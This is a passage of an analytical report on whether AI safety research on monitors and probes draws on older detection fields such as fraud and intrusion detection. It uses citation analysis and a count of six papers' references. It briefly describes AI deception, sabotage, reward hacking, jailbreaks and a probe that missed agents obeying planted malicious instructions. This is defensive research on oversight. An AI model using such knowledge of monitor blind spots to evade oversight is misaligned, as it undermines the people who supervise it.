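# Research Fields That Hold Knowledge AI Safety Lacks: Evidence from Citations and Five Cases

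## What it means for one field to hold knowledge another lacks

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. The harm may come from people misusing a system or from misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that the system's developers did not intend. Much of the practical work now consists of building monitors, which are systems that watch an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and raise alarms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists close monitoring among the company's measures for models in internal use, and protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale" for models it has released.

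AI developers handle too many conversations for staff to read. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for eleven months Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran exchanges with contractors without the classifiers meant to catch help with biological weapons. The 133 million chats do not include the public's use. A second AI model could read everything, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a comparably capable model for this might double the cost. The team at Google DeepMind therefore worked on probes, small classifiers that turn the numbers a model computes internally while it runs (its activations) into a suspicion score. Their findings informed the probes that now run on Google's Gemini.

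People in other fields have long done work similar to an AI monitor's. Banks screen card payments for fraud, and network administrators screen traffic for intruders. Border gates compare faces with passports. Telephone banking systems distinguish a customer's voice from a recording of it, and arms inspectors choose a few sites to visit in a country that may be hiding something. In all of this work, someone may be trying to make something bad look harmless, and every false alarm wastes money or tries people's patience. Researchers in these fields have published on the problem for decades. Some of their work probably applies to AI monitors, and AI researchers probably already know some of it.

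### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, named the general problem "undiscovered public knowledge". Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, in an essay for the OECD, explain it as findings or hypotheses that are in the published literature but that nobody is aware of. This may be because nobody alive has read the article or, more interestingly, because the pieces are in separate articles with separate readers.

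*Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser's 1996 review of ten years' work, argues that one field can hold knowledge another lacks because researchers specialise. As science grows, they split into specialties small enough for a person to follow, and the number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the number of articles. The review sets two conditions for a pair of literatures to contain undiscovered knowledge. They must be complementary, meaning that together they yield useful information that neither yields alone, and noninteractive, meaning that neither cites the other and no later article cites both. In the standard pattern, one literature reports that A affects B and another reports that B affects C, but nobody has written that A might affect C.

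Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold shuts off the blood flow to the fingers. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* retells the reasoning:

1. Articles on Raynaud's reported that patients tend to have viscous blood, and platelets (the cells that start clots) that clump together readily.
2. Articles on fish oil reported that one of its fatty acids, eicosapentaenoic acid, lowers both blood viscosity and platelet clumping.
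3. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on how similar blood changes might ease Raynaud's. Together they implied that fish oil might ease Raynaud's, but no one had published that conclusion. The two groups of articles almost never cited each other, and neither shared references nor shared index terms revealed a link. Swanson had found the pair by trial and error.

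A double-blind clinical trial followed quickly. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah, at Albany Medical College, gave 32 patients capsules of fish oil or olive oil and then exposed their hands to cold. According to their full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Eleven of the fish-oil patients had primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs by itself, and had an attack in the first test. Five of them had no attack when tested again at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease, did not benefit.

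In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took an early report of the trial as support for his main point. The support was modest because the trial was small, the comparison of five patients with one only just reached the usual standard of significance, and the reasoning had not predicted that the benefit would be limited to the primary form. The inference across two literatures was sound but only half right, and an experiment was needed to show which half was right. Swanson's next case gained wider support. He proposed in 1988 that a lack of magnesium plays a part in migraine, and by 1996 more than twelve research groups had reported results in favour of this.

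A harder objection concerns how Swanson chose his topics. The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that he had Raynaud's and suffered from migraines himself. He could have examined an astronomical number of pairs of topics, most of which lead nowhere, but he examined ones he had personal reasons to think about. The yield since then has also been modest. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main groups using the method. The same caution applies to anyone who compares an old field with a young one to look for neglected knowledge, because resemblances are easy to find.

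Borrowing a method for AI monitors requires a step that the fish oil case did not. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) distinguishes five forms of undiscovered public knowledge. One is a conclusion that nobody has drawn from two or more premises, as in the fish oil case. Another is "solutions to analogous problems", which would include a method from fraud detection if it helped an AI monitor. (The others are a hidden refutation, a set of weak tests that add up, and a hidden correlation.) Blood viscosity is the same quantity in both medical literatures, so the two premises about fish oil can be combined. Fraud detection and AI monitoring share no such quantity, so someone has to show that the two problems are alike in the respect that makes the method work, and they may not be.

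### What AI monitors look for

In these comparisons, AI safety researchers are people who publish on preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether they work at an AI developer, a university or an independent institute. A network engineer who puts a language model inside an intrusion detector does not count as one, because that work is still intrusion detection.

Their monitors have four main targets. Deception is an AI system misleading the people or programs that oversee it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), among others, reports that probes can detect deception from a model's activations, often before the problematic text appears. Misuse is a person using the system to do harm. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts the cases the company disrupted into seven areas, including cyber operations, biological misuse, scams and the illicit copying of models. Sabotage is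 an AI system deliberately spoiling its assigned work, for instance by planting a flaw in code. Cheating on tasks, or reward hacking, is an AI system earning a high score by a trick without doing what the task was for.

Only misuse involves a human adversary of a kind familiar to fraud analysts. In the other three, the monitor watches the AI system itself, and each result about thieves must be checked separately to see whether it applies to a model that games its tests.

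### The vocabulary of detection

The same few terms describe how well any detector works. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are bad.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless cases | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The *detection rate*, which many papers call the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three alarms in four are therefore false, even though the detection and false-alarm rates both look good. Those two rates each come from a single row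 of the table, so they do not depend on how common bad cases are. Precision combines both rows, so it falls as bad cases become rarer.

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Recent papers usually give both. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from the developer Reflection AI that detects 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold that flags at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations. A language model reading the same text detected 72.7%. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude judged each of its own conversations just after responding. At a false-alarm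 rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

Zhang and colleagues measure agreement with another classifier, so harm that both classifiers miss does not lower the score. Alfano and colleagues chose difficult harmless conversations for their validation set, so the 5% rate on those may not be 5% on ordinary traffic. A rate that high on ordinary traffic would be a problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier system from the same line of work refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that this and the computation it required limited its deployment.

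The remaining term is *AUROC*, the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but can mislead anyone who has to run one. Suppose that, in the same 1,000 conversations, 50 of the harmless ones score above all 20 bad ones and the other 930 score below them. The AUROC is 930/980, or about 0.95, which most readers would call excellent. But if at most 49 false alarms are allowed, the 5% in the table, the threshold has to be above at least one of those 50 harmless conversations. It is then also above all 20 bad ones, so the monitor catches none of them.

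Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a real case close to this. The monitor watched an AI agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction and predicted whether the agent would obey. Its AUROC was 0.922, but with the threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao labels this evidence insufficient because the test fell short of the 40 such cases required beforehand. In two better-supported tests in the same paper, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 also missed bad cases, though a smaller share, detecting 64% and 72% of them at their 5% false-alarm settings.

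Part of the problem in Gao's first example is that the AUROC was calculated on single attempts, while the alarm threshold applied to groups of ten attempts at one task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten. The same reported false-alarm rate can therefore mean very different workloads for the person who answers the alarms, depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per group.

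### When a result counts as lost

Swanson's conditions say when two literatures might have something to offer each other. They do not say whether a particular finding is worth carrying across, and since AI monitoring involves analogous problems more than shared premises, the test has to be stricter. A finding counts as a lost result for AI safety if all of the following hold:

- It is well supported at home. Several studies, a proof or long practical use stand behind it, and specialists in the older field still accept it.
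- It bears on a live problem in AI safety, one that people who build or evaluate monitors have now.
- AI safety papers do not use it.
- Somebody has tested whether it transfers to AI systems, or could do so with a feasible experiment or calculation.

Fish oil would have met the requirements in 1986. The blood studies existed, Raynaud's patients needed a treatment, nobody had published the connection, and a trial with 32 people could test it. The last requirement rules out loose comparisons such as "AI is like a spy", which no experiment could refute. It does not require the test to have succeeded. A result that somebody tries on AI monitors and that fails is no longer a candidate for import, but the failure is still useful to know about.

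Smalheiser and colleagues describe a trade-off in which hypotheses further from what a field already accepts are more surprising but less likely to be true. The candidates most likely to be true are therefore the ones AI researchers are most likely to have thought of already. A simple yes or no about whether AI safety "has" a result thus loses too much information, and four statuses describe the situation better.

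A result is *absent* if AI safety papers do not use it under any name. It is *rediscovered* if AI safety researchers worked it out independently after the older field published it. It has *arrived by another route* if they took it from somewhere else, such as a statistics course or a machine learning textbook, where it may no longer be connected to the field that first established it. It is *in use with credit* if they apply it and cite where it came from, as Kramár and colleagues do. Their accurate design that uses the least compute uses a probe to classify the clear cases and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. They note that such cascades have a long history in machine learning and cite a paper from 2001. Only an absent result is lost, though a rediscovered one may have been lost for years.

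Citations cannot show that nobody has noticed a connection between two literatures. Swanson and Smalheiser said their method concerned "the state of the record". Whether a connection had occurred to some scientist who never wrote it down was, in their view, a private matter that would remain conjecture. Swanson (1989) argued in *Response* that if many articles cite both literatures together, other people have almost certainly seen the link, and one can drop the hypothesis. If few or none do, the link is "eligible for further study", which is a much weaker claim than that nobody knows of it.

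For monitors, the gap between *not cited* and *not known* is probably wider than it was in medicine. An engineer can know that false alarms outnumber real detections when attacks are rare without having read a paper on intrusion detection, and may leave out a reference because of page limits or because the point seems like common knowledge. Zhang and colleagues report their detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, which shows they understand why the threshold matters, whichever works they cite. Conversely, an author may list an old paper among the related work and then evaluate a monitor as if that paper didn't exist. A reference list can show that credit was given, but to tell whether a result is absent, was rediscovered or came in by another route, somebody has to read how the researchers set the threshold, what they counted as a case and which attacks they tried. Even then, a finding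 of absence depends on how thorough the search was, and a single paper that uses the result is enough to overturn it.

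## How gaps between research fields are measured, and what is known for AI safety

Finding out whether a paper uses an old result can take hours of reading. Counting the papers it cites is much faster, because databases such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex hold records of more than 200 million papers. Studies of the distance between fields therefore usually begin by counting citations or co-authorships.

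Every measure of a gap between fields needs a baseline, because a raw count does not show a gap by itself. If AI safety papers cite biometrics 20 times, that could be neglect, or it could be about the number to expect given how little there is to cite. The choice of baseline can make the same gap look wide or disappear.

### Citation propensity

The *citation propensity* from field A to field B is the share of A's citations that go to B, divided by the share that a baseline predicts. A value of 1 means that A cites B as often as predicted, and a value of 0.2 means a fifth as often.

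In an invented example, papers on AI monitoring make 2,000 citations to a pool of 10,000 papers, 500 of which are about biometrics. Twenty of the citations, or 1%, go to biometrics papers.

| Baseline | Expected share | Expected citations | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics' share of all papers in the pool | 5% | 100 | 0.2 |
| Biometrics' share of the citations that everyone makes into the pool | 2% | 40 | 0.5 |
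| Biometrics' share of the recent papers in the pool | 1% | 20 | 1.0 |

The first baseline assumes that authors pick papers to cite at random. The second adjusts for biometrics papers being cited less by everyone. The third adjusts for age. If most biometrics papers are old and people who build AI monitors seldom cite old papers, they will cite little biometrics even if they aren't avoiding the subject. All three baselines are defensible, so "a fifth of the expected rate" means little unless the author names the one used.

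*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies the first kind of baseline to three neighbouring communities in AI: natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language), machine learning and computer vision. It covers 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024. It reports that from 2022 to 2024 each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected.

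That range comes from links that software inferred from the text of the papers, for instance because two abstracts were very similar, not from actual citations. Muntakim and colleagues repeated the calculation on 138,049 real citations and got slightly lower values: 1.99 for NLP, 2.26 for machine learning and 2.12 for vision. One of the gaps also disappeared, because vision papers cited machine learning a little more than expected (1.12), while the inferred links had put them a little below (0.86). The gap between NLP and vision was wide in both calculations, with propensities of about 0.1 or less in each direction.

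These numbers can mislead because the highest propensity a field can have to cite itself depends on its size. NLP papers make up 41% of the collection, so NLP's score could not exceed 2.4 even if its papers cited only each other. Its actual score of 1.99 means that about 82% of its counted citations went to other NLP papers. Machine learning makes up 29% of the collection, and its higher score of 2.26 corresponds to about 65%. NLP therefore cites itself the most by share, even though it has the lowest propensity of the three fields. A field as small as AI safety could score 20 or 30 while directing a similar share of its citations to itself.

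The calculation is also limited to citations between the 32,559 papers in the collection, with a median of four per citing paper. The machine learning field includes only one conference, NeurIPS. If a vision paper cites a journal on fraud detection, for example, that citation isn't in the data.

### Shuffled labels

Propensity is a ratio, but it does not show how large a ratio could arise by chance. To estimate that, researchers use a *null model*, an artificial version of the data with the pattern of interest removed. The most common way to make one is to shuffle the field labels.

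Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026), in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, give a clear example. Agent-based models simulate many individuals, such as animals, patients or cells, that follow rules and affect one another. The mathematics is much the same whichever of these they represent, so a method that ecologists invent should often be of use to cancer researchers. The authors proceeded as follows:

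1. A language model assigned 7,285 biological articles to ecology, epidemiology, oncology or a remainder category.
2. For each subfield, they calculated the share of its citations that went to articles in the same subfield.
3. They shuffled the labels at random among articles published in the same year and left the citations as they were.
4. They recalculated the shares, and repeated the shuffle 1,000 times.

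| Subfield | Citations that stay inside | Range with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 83% | 58–65% |
| Epidemiology | 81% | 12–16% |
| Oncology | 69% | 2–5% |

The share of a field's citations that stay within the field depends partly on the field's size. Ecology has the highest share of the three, but half of the articles are about ecology, so an author who cited at random would cite ecology about half the time. Oncology has the lowest share, yet that share is more than twelve times what the shuffled labels produce.

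Shuffling within each year also deals with part of the age problem from the invented case, because the artificial fields publish as much in each year as the real ones did. But the comparison is still undemanding. Cancer researchers cite papers on tumours more readily than papers on deer, so almost any real field will look more separate from other fields than a random one does. Pugh and colleagues call random assignment "only a minimal baseline" and add that, without a comparison to other fields, they cannot tell whether the separation they found is unusually strong. A study of AI safety would have the same difficulty. It would be unsurprising to find that AI safety cites fraud detection less than chance, and more informative to know whether another field that also builds detectors cites fraud detection more than AI safety does.

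### The diversity of a field's citations

Propensity describes one pair of fields at a time. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a single number for how widely a field's citations are spread across fields, the *citation field diversity index*. It is 1 − Σp², where p is each cited field's share of the citations and the sum runs over all fields. This is the probability that two citations drawn at random go to different fields. If all citations go to one field, the index is 0. If 80% go to one field and 10% to each of two others, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.34. An even spread over the 23 fields in their data would give 0.96.

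The study examined about 77,000 NLP papers and 3.1 million citations from them. Between 1980 and 2020, the index for NLP's outgoing citations fell by 0.18, while the average over all 23 fields rose by 0.08. The share of NLP's citations that went to computer science rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020, and the share that went to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020.

The baseline here is the comparison with other fields, and NLP's 40% in 2022 is close to the average for the 23 fields. In 1980, when the figure was 5%, there was hardly any NLP to cite. Shuffling the labels would show how much of the rise came from growth in the number of NLP papers, but the paper has no such test for this figure.

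The citation shares are safer to rely on than the index. Wahle and colleagues report an overall index of 0.57 for NLP's outgoing citations, but they also report that 81.8% of those citations go to computer science. With one share that large, the index for the pooled citations cannot exceed 1 − 0.818², or 0.33. The higher value may be an average that gives more weight to earlier decades, when NLP authors cited more widely.

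For AI monitors, a more basic obstacle is that the index treats computer science as one field, which includes most of intrusion detection, biometrics and speech technology. If one group of AI safety researchers cited only machine learning and another also cited those three areas, both could score close to zero. Finer categories help only a little. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measures diversity by entropy, which likewise rises as citations spread more evenly, and finds that 20% of the literature cited in AI and machine learning comes from engineering disciplines such as control engineering. That figure does not separate engineering papers about detecting intruders from those about steering cranes.

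### Who writes papers with whom

The other common approach uses co-authorship instead of reference lists. The share of co-authorships that join two people from the same group is called *homophily*. This share also has to be compared with a null model, because if two groups of equal size mixed freely, about half of their collaborations would still be between members of the same group.

The best-known figures for AI safety are of this kind. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how AI safety researchers collaborate with AI ethics researchers, who work on topics such as bias, fairness and accountability. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Most authors had only one paper in this set,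 so the author network covers the 4,564 who had at least two.

The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Roytburg and Miller state that this is well above what shuffled labels give, but they do not report the shuffled value. It can be estimated from two of their other figures: 73.5% of the safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of the ethics researchers' were with others in ethics. If people in groups of the relative size that these figures imply paired up at random, about 51% of collaborations would stay within a group. The separation is real, but its size should be judged by how far 83% exceeds 51%.

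The three percentages are also exactly consistent with each other if every collaboration counted joins two people labelled "safety" or "ethics". But 51% of the authors in the network have keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left out these authors' collaborations or assigned each author to one field. If they had kept the mixed authors as a third group and included their collaborations in the total, the share of collaborations within a single field would have been lower.

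The paper's second claim is that a small group connects the two communities. According to the abstract, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the bridging connections. The underlying table counts authors instead, and in it the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration would therefore exist even if the labels were random, because a few prolific people connect almost everyone in co-authorship networks. A less prominent result is better evidence of a gap between the communities, though the gap is modest. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% expected from random labels.

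None of these numbers covers the older fields of detection. The language model that filtered the papers had instructions that listed work on "traditional cybersecurity threats" as an example of what is not AI safety, so the study could hardly have found a link to intrusion detection. The study also excludes preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. Roytburg and Miller give sensible reasons: preprints may not represent the community well, many would appear twice, and finding all the relevant ones would be infeasible. But excluding them is a serious loss for a study of AI safety. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the intended goals, but only 707 research papers from the main preprint server. Most conference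 data would miss both the forum articles and the preprints.

In 2026 a group of doctoral students in social science mapped co-authorship inside AI safety, using 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected network, linked by a small number of people who have worked at several institutions, often in both universities and companies. The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works and checking against reading lists, so the map covers what practitioners regard as the core of the field, and a broader selection might look less connected.

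The students considered adding citations but decided against it. In a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, they saw no convincing way to weigh the citations of an old paper against those of a new one. It is also hard to tell whether a citation signals approval or disagreement, whereas co-authors publicly acknowledge that they worked together. The students were also more interested in collaboration than in influence.

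These are good reasons in a study of collaboration, but they matter less when looking for neglected fields. An uncited paper has no citations to interpret as approval or disagreement. Co-authorship would miss most of the relevant borrowing between fields, because an engineer can use a result from fraud detection without meeting a fraud analyst.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence. It classifies how safety and ethics papers refer to each other's field, and finds that 75% of the ethics papers never refer to safety. Even among papers that mention the other field, the most common pattern is disengagement, so a mention is weak evidence that a paper uses the other field's work.

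### How old the cited work is

Many of the results that AI monitors might borrow are decades old, so it matters how far back AI researchers read. Two groups have measured this for neighbouring fields using the age of a citation, which is the year of the citing paper minus the year of the cited one. They disagree about how to interpret the results.

*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) compared NLP with 20 broad fields between 1980 and 2023. NLP had the lowest average citation age, at 9.4 years, compared with 9.6 for machine learning and 14.9 for history. The share of NLP's citations that were more than ten years old rose until 2015 and has since fallen by 12.8%. Citation amnesia means failing to cite relevant older work. The paper acknowledges that citation age alone cannot establish this, because someone has to judge which older work was relevant.

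Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, think the fall is natural. They analysed preprints in 15 fields from 2013 to 2022:

| Field | Mean citation age, 2013 | Mean citation age, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.6 years | 7.2 years |
| NLP | 10.9 years | 6.2 years |
| Computer vision | 9.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 years | 7.6 years |
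| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 years | 14.2 years |
| Statistical methodology | 13.3 years | 14.7 years |

All four AI fields examined show a steep fall in the age of the papers they cite, and these fields also grew fastest. When a field grows quickly, most of its papers are recent, and new methods soon replace old ones. On this view, NLP papers cite recent work because the field is growing, not because NLP researchers are unusually prone to neglecting older work.

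Wahle and colleagues tested the growth explanation by dividing the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers. The decline remained, and they concluded that growth does not directly drive it. But this adjustment cannot settle the question, because growth alone would lower the adjusted age. If a field's output rose from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while its citation age stayed the same, the larger divisor would reduce the adjusted age by a quarter.

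A more suitable null model assumes that authors pick citations at random from everything their field has published. If output has always grown at a steady rate of r a year, the average citation is then about 1/r years old. Nguyen and Eger note that submissions to the main NLP conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, or about 0.18 a year, which gives an average age of about five and a half years. The observed average in 2022 was 6.2 years. The comparison is rough, because NLP grew more slowly in earlier decades, which would raise the expected age, and because NLP authors also cite other fields. Still, it suggests that growth could account for most of NLP's tendency to cite recent work.

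Wahle and colleagues leave open whether the short memory does any harm. Nguyen and Eger's point that knowledge goes out of date is convincing for methods that better ones have replaced. It is less convincing for arithmetic, such as the effect of a low base rate on precision, which has not changed since people first worked it out for detecting network intruders.

The dispute affects how to interpret a low count of citations from AI safety to another field. If references are six or seven years old on average, papers will seldom cite a result from around 2000, whatever field it came from. So if AI safety papers rarely cite old work on intrusion detection, it helps to compare how often they cite equally old work on machine learning. If they rarely cite either, the age of the work explains most of the gap.

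### The count that nobody has published

No study published by early December 2026 appears to measure how often AI safety papers cite intrusion detection, biometrics, speech technology, fraud analytics or inspection theory. Several studies measure related things in different ways.

In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues collected 1,679 preprints cited by the 707 alignment papers. They used these preprints as contrasting examples to train a classifier that distinguishes alignment research from the rest of AI, and did not sort them by field. Sorting them now would only partly show which fields alignment research cites, because the collection leaves out cited works that are not on the same preprint server. Much of the older research on detection appeared in journals and conference proceedings before preprints became common in those fields.

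Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science that groups papers by the citations between them. They found eight clusters related to safety, with 15,197 papers in total. One cluster, with 967 papers, is mainly about attacks on machine learning systems but also includes some work that uses AI for cybersecurity. Citations therefore connect the two kinds of work closely enough for the map to group them together, but the map does not show how many citations run between them or in which direction.

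Other studies measure growth, topics or influence rather than what AI safety draws from other fields. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) documents the field's growth since 2015. *Whose Safety?* (2026) measures the topics and vocabulary of 69,344 papers from ten venues. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examines citations from other fields to papers on the safety of language models, and finds that these papers influence more than four scientific fields on average. Influence on medicine, one of the fields it names, is not evidence that safety researchers have read medical research.

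The closest model for the missing study is *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), which covers explainable AI, the effort to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It counts citations between that field and others, such as philosophy and psychology, and then looks at which papers receive them. When computer scientists working on explainable AI cite philosophy, a short list of top papers accounts for 32% of the citations. It would also matter which papers are cited in research on AI monitors, because a hundred citations to intrusion detection could mean that researchers know the field well, or that they copy the same two references from one another.

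A comparable study of AI safety would have to include preprints and forum posts, and use labels fine enough to separate biometrics from the rest of computer science. It would also need a baseline that accounts for age and a comparison field that builds its own detectors. No one has done such a study yet, so the available evidence is smaller-scale and comes from the reference lists of individual papers on monitoring.

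## What recent papers on monitoring AI systems cite

The count below covers the reference lists of six papers from 2026, each of which proposes or tests a way to detect lying, rule-breaking or misuse in a language model. The sample is small, but it gives some idea of which earlier work people who build AI monitors draw on.

Two of the papers share authors at FAR.AI, a research organisation that works on AI safety. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model had reason to know was false. When tested on AI agents with a hidden second task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a probe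 during training to decide which responses an expensive reviewer should see. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest.

Two more papers are about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce something it would otherwise refuse. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) track how closely a prompt resembles known harmless prompts as the model processes it, layer by layer. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) look for the layers that react most strongly to a jailbreak and skip them. Skipping them blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and spoiled the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts.

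The remaining two papers examine detectors more generally. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds that keep false alarms below a chosen limit. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors meant to check a text against a written rule use the rule at all.

A hit in the table is a reference to research on intrusion detection, biometrics, speech technology, fraud analytics or inspection.

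| Paper | References | Hits | References from before 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues | 55 | 0 | 6 |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | 102 | 0, with one doubtful case | 5 |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Schirmer and colleagues | 66 | 0 | 1 |
| Sadhu and colleagues | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 381 | 0, with one doubtful case | 12 |

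The doubtful case is a 2003 conference paper on improving the one-class support vector machine, which learns what normal data look like and flags everything else. Its title mentions anomaly detection but not intrusions, although such methods were often used to catch intruders at the time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues probably cite it because they tried a one-class support vector machine as an alternative to their main method. It did worse, averaging an AUROC of 0.878 over three attacks, compared with 0.938 for the main method.

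A keyword search of the lists would have returned several hits, all false. The lie-detector paper cites one article from *Biometrics* and two from *Biometrika*, but these are statistics journals, unrelated to recognising faces or fingerprints. *Telling FIBS* cites a report with "Intrusion" in its title, but the report is a timeline of an incident involving an AI agent, not research on detection. Three of the lists contain papers about "auditing", but these are all about auditing AI models or benchmarks.

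### How little six papers can show

Some papers on AI monitoring do cite the older fields. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which is not in the table, argues for judging a monitor by its worst attack and cites two classic works on intrusion detection. Six reference lists provide very little evidence of how common such papers are.

When none of n randomly chosen papers cites any of the five fields, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for a proportion estimated from a small sample) runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For six papers, the upper end is 3.84/9.84, or 39%. If a third of all monitoring papers cited at least one of the five fields, a random sample of six would still contain no such paper about 9% of the time. Ten papers without such a citation would lower the upper end only to 28%. Lowering it to 10% would take 35 papers, and lowering it to 5% would take 73.

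Adding *Beyond AUROC* changes the result to one paper in seven, with an interval from 3% to 51%. Leaving it out and counting the doubtful 2003 paper as a hit gives one in six, with an interval from 3% to 56%. The result therefore depends heavily on single papers and classifications.

References in the same list are not independent. An author who knows biometrics may cite five papers on it at once, and one who doesn't will cite none. We therefore can't treat the 381 references as the sample, even though zero in 381 would give an upper limit of only 1%. The papers are not fully independent either, since the two from FAR.AI share at least 13 references.

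The Wilson interval also assumes a random sample, but this one was picked by hand. Some of the searches used to find papers included the names of the older fields, which should have made citations to those fields easier to find. Finding none is therefore slightly stronger evidence that such citations are rare, though how much stronger is unknown.

Two of the papers may not belong to AI safety. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues are security researchers, and Kadali and Papalexakis list data mining among the subjects of their paper. Excluding both papers leaves four lists, with 231 references and an upper limit of 49%. If both are included, the security researchers don't clearly cite intrusion detection more than the others do, although a reader might have expected them to.

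### What the six papers cite instead

Recent papers on monitoring AI systems mostly cite other recent work on language models. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper on filters against jailbreaks, appears in three of the six reference lists. So do *Llama Guard*, which introduced a model for screening conversations, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Citing these papers is sensible because a new monitor has to outperform the methods they describe.

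Only 12 of the 381 references, or 3%, date from before 2010. Eight of those describe statistical methods, such as measures of agreement between two judges. Two are about anomaly detection, one is about image processing, and one is about the trade-off between security and ease of use. The papers cite very little work on intrusion detection from before 2010, but they also cite very little on machine learning from that period.

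This makes the zero less surprising. Even if one in ten of the old references in papers like these went to the five fields, which would be a generous share, a set of twelve would include none from those fields about 28% of the time. Age cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people still publish on fraud, biometrics and intrusion detection, and none of the other 369 references is clearly from those fields either.

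### A passing mention, an analogy and a result put to use

Counting citations weights them all equally, although they serve different purposes. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask how the citing paper would differ if the cited work had never existed.

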